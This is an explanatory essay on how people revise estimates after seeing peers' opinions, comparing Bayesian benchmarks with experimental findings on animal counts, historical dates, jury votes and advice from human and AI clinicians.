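If everyone is equally accurate, the weight on the mean of n peers' estimates should be n/(n + 1), which is a half for one peer, two thirds for two and three quarters for three. A participant who sees the estimates of three peers as accurate as she is should therefore move 75% of the way to their mean. Her final answer is then the plain average of the four estimates, and its standard deviation is half that of her first estimate.

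Even when errors are shared, the right weight on the mean of equally accurate peers never falls below 0.5. If all four people's errors are equally correlated, the plain average is still best. If the peers' errors are correlated with each other but not with hers, she should give the peers less weight, moving 60% of the way to their mean at a correlation of 0.5. If the peers have copied each other, she should treat them as one person and move halfway.

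### Three peers and a picture of animals

In an experiment from *Strategies for integrating disparate social information*, 95 Americans looked at a picture of a group of animals for six seconds and estimated how many there were. They then saw the estimates of three earlier participants beside their own and gave a second estimate. They got no feedback, and their pay depended on the accuracy of one estimate drawn from the 30 rounds.

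The researchers picked the three peers from a pool of 100 people. In 20 of the rounds, the mean of the peers' estimates was about the same relative distance from the participant's own, in the direction of the truth, and only the arrangement of the three estimates varied. In the other ten rounds, the researchers chose the peers at random to make the pattern less obvious. The table shows the shifts measured in the experiment, with invented example estimates for a participant who says 60 and sees peers with a mean of 80.

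| Arrangement of the peers | Example | Average shift towards their mean |
|---|---|---|
| All three close together | 78, 80, 82 | 42% |
| Evenly spread | 65, 80, 95 | 29% |
| One near, two far | 65, 87, 88 | 28% |
| Two fairly near, one far | 72, 73, 95 | 37% |

The formula gives 75% in every row because the mean is the same in each. Participants moved at most slightly more than half that far.

A low opinion of other people's ability doesn't explain the shortfall. When Gradassi and colleagues ran a similar animal-counting task with one peer, participants gave that peer a weight of 0.37. A Bayesian would do the same if she thought a peer's error variance was 1.7 times her own, and she would move 64% of the way to the mean of three such peers. She would move only 42% if she thought their variance was 4 times her own, and 28% if she thought it was nearly 8 times. The second and third peers seem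 to have added very little to the influence of the first.

The arrangement of the peers' estimates also mattered. When one peer's estimate was close to the participant's, she was more likely to keep her own or adopt that peer's. When none was close, she was more likely to compromise, but she rarely went beyond the nearest peer's estimate, which severely limits the shift. If she starts at 60 and her peers are at 65, 80 and 95, stopping at 65 takes her only a quarter of the way to their mean.

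In a separate block of five rounds, participants saw no picture, only four other people's estimates in the same kinds of arrangement as in the main task. Their answers were close to the plain average, though they gave slightly more weight to estimates that lay close together. The small shifts in the main task therefore don't come from an inability to combine four numbers. Soll and Mannes found the same difference between revising one's own estimate and combining other people's. The comparison can't show whether people were attached to their own number or to their memory of the picture, since participants in this block had neither.

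### How a close peer blunts the others

The researchers modelled these revisions in two stages. The participant first keeps her estimate with some probability, which depends on how close the nearest peer is. If she doesn't keep it, she compromises by Bayes' rule:

revised estimate = (x/s² + y₁/t₁² + y₂/t₂² + y₃/t₃²) / (1/s² + 1/t₁² + 1/t₂² + 1/t₃²)

Here x is her own estimate and the y's are the peers' estimates. This is the precision formula, except that each peer has a separate variance, which can grow with the distance of that peer's estimate from hers and from the other peers'.

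A made-up rule illustrates this effect. Her own variance is 100, and each peer's variance is 20 times the distance from her estimate. In the example with peers at 65, 87 and 88, the peers' variances are 100, 540 and 560. The near peer counts as much as she does and the other two count for much less, so she moves 6.3 towards the peers' mean, or 32% of the way. With peers at 78, 80 and 82, all three variances are around 400, and she moves 43%. The other two arrangements give 31% and 39%. These figures are close to the real shifts partly by luck, because both the rule and the estimates are invented, but the mechanism is general. A peer who agrees with her adds precision near her own estimate, so distant peers move her less.

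The researchers fitted all 16 combinations of four model features and compared how well each predicted answers left out of the fitting. Three features improved the predictions: the chance of keeping the initial estimate, the lower weight for peers far from the participant, and the lower weight for peers far from the other peers. The third had a weaker effect than the second. A separate chance of adopting the nearest peer's estimate didn't help, perhaps because a compromise can produce the same number.

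The best version also predicted the average shifts in the ten rounds with random peers, which the researchers had not used to fit it. It could also reconcile two results about single peers. A close peer gets the most weight if the participant compromises, as Yaniv found, but also makes her more likely to keep her original estimate, as Schultze and colleagues found. Together, these effects give peers at intermediate distances the most influence.

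Parts of this behaviour are reasonable. Someone who suspects a peer may be guessing should trust nearby estimates more, as in Martins's model, and two independent peers who agree are more likely to know something. The tendency to keep one's own estimate when a peer agrees with it is harder to defend, because that agreement is no reason to ignore the other two peers.

The researchers also simulated people who see ten peers in two opposed camps, while their own estimate lies between the camps and slightly nearer to one. Simulated people who strongly favoured peers with estimates close to their own moved towards the nearer camp and away from the overall mean, while those with a weak preference moved towards the mean. Balanced information could therefore push some people to one side. The researchers assumed that people handle ten peers as they handle three, and simulated only one revision.

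### Dropping the furthest opinions

An earlier experiment suggested that people ignore the opinions furthest from their own. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky asked 170 students for the dates of 24 historical events, then showed them two, four or eight estimates drawn at random from a pool of 90. Students earned a bonus for each final answer with a smaller than average error.

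| Opinions shown | Students who saw them | Kept their own estimate | Reduction in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 38% | 27% |
| 4 | 61 | 39% | 28% |
| 8 | 54 | 40% | 33% |

If everyone's errors were independent and followed the same bell curve, averaging would reduce the error by 42%, 55% and 67%. Students make some of the same mistakes, which limits the gain. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two people's errors, for example, averaging would reduce the error by 27%, 34% and 39%. But shared errors can't explain the whole shortfall, because simple rules for combining the same opinions gave more accurate estimates. The median, or middle value, of a student's own estimate and the others was more accurate than the student's final answer in all three groups.

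Yaniv and Milyavsky then tested which simple rule came closest to what the students did. With four or eight opinions, the best match was egocentric trimming, in which a person drops the one or two opinions furthest from her own and averages the rest. With two opinions, the median matched best and egocentric trimming came second. With eight, egocentric trimming did not match significantly better than keeping the initial estimate, so the result shows more clearly that students favoured their own estimates than which rule they followed.

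Consensus trimming, by contrast, drops the opinions furthest from the center of the group. Suppose a student guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, then sees four peers' estimates of 1850, 1865, 1872 and 1900. Egocentric trimming removes 1850 and 1865, the two furthest from her own, and the remaining three average 1892. Consensus trimming removes the lowest and the highest, 1850 and her own 1905, and the rest average 1879. The canal opened in 1869, so consensus trimming reduces her error from 23 years to 10.

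In the experiment, consensus trimming and the median beat a plain average when students saw four or eight opinions. Yaniv and Milyavsky attribute this to the distribution of errors, which includes more wild guesses than a bell curve would. If one person in ten is wildly wrong, a set of four advisers has a 34% chance of including at least one. Dropping an extreme opinion is therefore sensible when the participant can tell which one is extreme, but the students mistakenly judged extremeness by distance from their own answer.

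A second experiment, with 75 participants, used invented advice so that the researchers could control its distance from each participant's own estimate. Each participant saw one near and one far opinion, each of which could point towards the truth or away from it. Participants gave the average of the two opinions a weight of 0.46 when both pointed towards the truth and 0.37 when both pointed away from it. Weighting their own estimate and the two opinions equally would have given 0.67. The weight was unreliable when the opinions fell on opposite sides of the participant's estimate, because it is a ratio whose denominator is small when the average opinion is close to that estimate. Regressions of the final estimates showed that the near opinion counted for more than the far one, though one of the methods suggested the reverse for the less informed half of participants.

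These weights and those in the animal task are close to the 0.37 that people typically give a single unknown peer. The benchmark weight rises from 0.50 for one peer to 0.67 for two and 0.75 for three, but people seem to move roughly the same fraction of the way toward their peers' estimates however many peers they see. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different questions and participants.

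### Votes on a true-or-false claim

Averaging makes less sense when the question is whether a claim is true. Suppose N people vote on it and X say it is true. One Bayesian rule puts the probability that the claim is true at

(X + 1) / (N + 2)

The rule for estimating an adviser's hit rate can also be applied to votes, with "true" and "false" votes in place of right and wrong answers. It adds one vote to each side and takes the share of "true" votes, so if 15 of 20 people say a claim is true, it gives 16/22, or 73%. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if every probability is equally likely at the start and each voter's chance of saying "true" equals the probability that the claim is true. A participant who already has an opinion counts it as extra votes. If she is as sure as someone who has heard 8 votes for and 2 against, she starts from those votes instead of one on each side and ends at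 23/30, or 77%.

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose a different rule for people who state probabilities. Each person converts her probability into odds, the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, and multiplies her odds by everyone else's. If p and q are two people's probabilities, both should end at

pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

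Multiplying two people's odds can give a result more extreme than either starting point. Easwaran and colleagues describe a doctor who is 97% sure of a dosage and an equally qualified colleague who, working independently, is 96% sure. Averaging would make the first doctor less confident after hearing that the second agrees with her. Multiplying odds of about 32 by odds of 24 gives about 99.9%. Multiplying also gives the same answer whatever order the opinions arrive in, whereas averaging can give different answers. Someone at 0.3 who averages with a peer at 0.5 and then with one at 0.8 ends at 0.6, but she ends at 0.525 if she meets them in the reverse order.

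Multiplying odds agrees with Bayes' theorem under a particular assumption about the peer. In its simplest form, the chance that he reports a probability q is proportional to q if the claim is true and to 1 − q if it is false. A report of 50% then leaves the estimate unchanged. With several peers, their reports must also be independent given whether the claim is true.

The two rules differ most when a large group is almost evenly split. Easwaran and colleagues consider jurors who are each right 80% of the time. Each vote for the claim multiplies the odds by 4 and each vote against divides them by 4, so only the difference between the two vote counts matters. Ten unanimous jurors are therefore as convincing as a split of 1,010 to 1,000. The table adds a third rule, which starts with every reliability between 50% and 100% equally likely and infers the jurors' reliability from their votes.

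| Votes for and against | Counting votes | Multiplying odds (80% reliable) | Learning the reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 92% | 99.9999% | 99.95% |
| 15 and 5 | 73% | 99.9999% | 98.7% |
| 1,010 and 1,000 | 50.2% | 99.9999% | 59% |

All three columns apply Bayes' theorem correctly, each under its own assumptions. The last entry for multiplying odds seems absurd because it assumes that each juror is right 80% of the time, which a sensible person would stop believing after seeing a split of 1,010 to 1,000. If the assumption were true, about 1,600 of the 2,010 jurors would be on the correct side, and such a close split would almost never happen.

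### When peers repeat each other

Mulligan, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, objects that multiplying odds ignores dependence between peers. Suppose three professional bettors have equally good records. Two judge horses by how they look on the morning of the race, and the third uses a mathematical system. Each is 80% sure that the same horse will win. The rule takes the first bettor from 80% to 94% after she hears from either of the others. That increase is plausible if she hears from the third bettor, but the one who shares her method has told her nothing new, so she should stay at 80%. Mulligan thinks perfect independence is so rare that the rule is useless in practice, since jurors hear the same evidence and weather forecasters read the same radar.

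Easwaran and colleagues acknowledge the limit with their own example. A person who is 80% confident and hears from two peers who are 60% confident should move to 90%. But if the peers have already updated on each other's opinions, each reports 69%, and the same calculation gives 95% because it counts both opinions twice.

They suggest raising each peer's odds to a power, lower than 1 for a peer who partly repeats others and higher than 1 for a more reliable one. Mulligan replies that this can produce strange results. Someone at 40% who hears 70% from an expert and squares the expert's odds ends at 78%, surer than the expert. Squaring treats the expert as two independent peers who each say 70%, and two such peers would justify 78%. But if his 70% already reflects everything he knows, squaring counts his expertise twice.

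Mulligan prefers a formula by Genest and Schervish. With one peer it is

new probability = own probability + λ × (peer's report − expected report)

The expected report is what she thought the peer would say, and λ measures how much independent insight he has. She changes her estimate only if his report differs from what she expected. The bettor who shares her method reports exactly the 80% she expected, so she keeps her estimate. If she expected the mathematical bettor to say 40% and gives him a λ of 0.3, his report of 80% moves her to 92%. When she expects the peer to say what she herself thinks, the formula becomes the ordinary rule for moving part of the way toward his estimate, with λ as the weight on the peer. The formula is hard to use with a stranger because she has to settle on an expected report and a λ for every peer before hearing from them.

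### Juries in a game show

Three online experiments with 886 participants in the United States compared the three rules in the table with what people do. In the first two, participants imagined a game show in which a randomly chosen jury voted on whether a statement was true. They saw only the number of votes on each side, not the statement, and rated how likely it was to be true on a scale from 0 to 100.

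The first experiment used 18 juries of 8 to 98 people, which the researchers chose because the rules' predictions differed most for them. Participants' average judgements correlated at 0.92 with the vote-count rule, 0.79 with the rule that learns the jurors' reliability, and −0.08 with the rule that multiplies odds. The vote-count rule was the closest match for about three quarters of participants. The second experiment used 225 different juries of up to 58 people, and the vote-count rule again did best.

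These two experiments give only weak evidence that people reason in a Bayesian way. For a large jury, (X + 1)/(N + 2) is almost the same as X/N, the share of jurors who voted "true", so anyone who simply reported that percentage would look Bayesian. The test also put the rule of multiplying odds at a disadvantage, because participants never learned how reliable the jurors were. The researchers had to choose a reliability for the rule, and the best fit was around 51%, at which a margin of ten votes gives a probability of only 60%. Stating the reliability would have given people a reason to multiply.

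The third experiment reintroduced prior knowledge. Participants rated 18 trivia statements, ranging from common knowledge to the obscure, and said how confident they were. They then saw a jury's votes on each statement and rated it again. The vote-count rule, with each participant's first rating converted into extra votes, predicted the second ratings better than either rival rule. Predictions from the first rating alone or the votes alone were much worse. This time the vote-count rule was the best match for fewer than half of participants (43% or 48%, depending on the measure), and a mixture of rules predicted the ratings better than any single rule.

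*A Comment on “Learning from Aggregated Opinion”* reanalysed these experiments and reproduced the results almost perfectly, but found that the best-performing rule in the third experiment depends on the error measure. The vote-count rule did best on squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, while multiplying odds did best on absolute error. People also varied a great deal in how much weight they gave their own first judgement.

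### Human and AI clinicians

To measure how much weight each source gets, an experimenter has to fix how accurate the sources are. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) had 60 online participants play an assistant physician deciding which of two diseases a patient has. A nurse reports a symptom that points to the right disease 66.7% of the time. The patient's record also holds diagnoses from one to three clinicians, human or AI, who are each right 66.7% of the time and saw independent information. Participants chose a disease and said how likely they were to be right, and they earned more for correct choices and for confidence close to the true probability.

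Because every source is right two times in three, each one should double or halve the odds. Zhong and colleagues fitted

log odds of a disease = bias + a × (symptom) + b × (human diagnoses) + c × (AI diagnoses)

where each bracket adds up the log odds that Bayes' rule assigns to that evidence, counting evidence for the other disease as negative. A Bayesian would have a = b = c = 1.

The fitted weights were 1.41 for the symptom, 1.00 for human clinicians and 0.87 for AI clinicians. Participants gave human advice the right weight in absolute terms and overweighted their own information. If the symptom points to appendicitis but two human clinicians both disagree with that diagnosis, the true chance of appendicitis is 33%. The fitted weights imply that participants would put it at 40%, or 44% if the clinicians were AI systems, leaving out a small general bias towards appendicitis.

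The nurse supplies the symptom, as the hidden-dot game supplied the blue circle, so it is not quite the participant's own opinion. The symptom is also an observation, whereas a diagnosis depends on somebody's reasoning, so participants might have trusted the symptom more than a diagnosis with the same stated accuracy.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the small but statistically significant gap between human and AI advice (p = 0.007) to normative influence, meaning that people give a source more weight than its accuracy justifies. They also mention a simpler possibility, that people thought of several AI clinicians as one system and several humans as separate individuals. Given that belief, it would be correct to give a second AI diagnosis less weight, as it would not be independent of the first. The experimenters told participants that each clinician had independent information, but not whether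 the AI clinicians ran on the same program.

In the second study, 50 participants saw three AI clinicians against one human clinician, or the reverse. Bar charts showed the accuracies, which ranged from 56% to 99%. The weights fell to 0.72 for the symptom and 0.30 for both human and AI clinicians, so the preference for humans disappeared. In one scenario, three AI clinicians, each 65% accurate, favour one disease, while a human clinician and the symptom, each 55% accurate, favour the other. Bayes' rule gives the AI clinicians' diagnosis an 81% chance of being right, and the fitted weights give it about 59%.

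Participants sided with the three clinicians over the dissenter in 75% of cases when the three were more accurate, but in only about 32% when the dissenter was more accurate. Bayes' rule often recommends siding with a more accurate dissenter. For example, one clinician with an accuracy of 70% outweighs three with 55%, because the one opinion gives odds of 2.3 to 1 and the three together give odds of 1.8 to 1.

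Zhong and colleagues suggest that tracking different accuracies overloaded people, so they gave all the evidence less weight. The logarithmic scale offers another explanation, because on it one adviser who is right 99% of the time is worth 19 who are right 56% of the time. People who see 99% as only somewhat better than 80%, when its odds are about 25 times as high, would have low fitted weights even if they used the less accurate advisers well. Consistent with this, participants chose a disease only 68% of the time when the evidence made it 99% likely, the same rate as when it was 56% likely.
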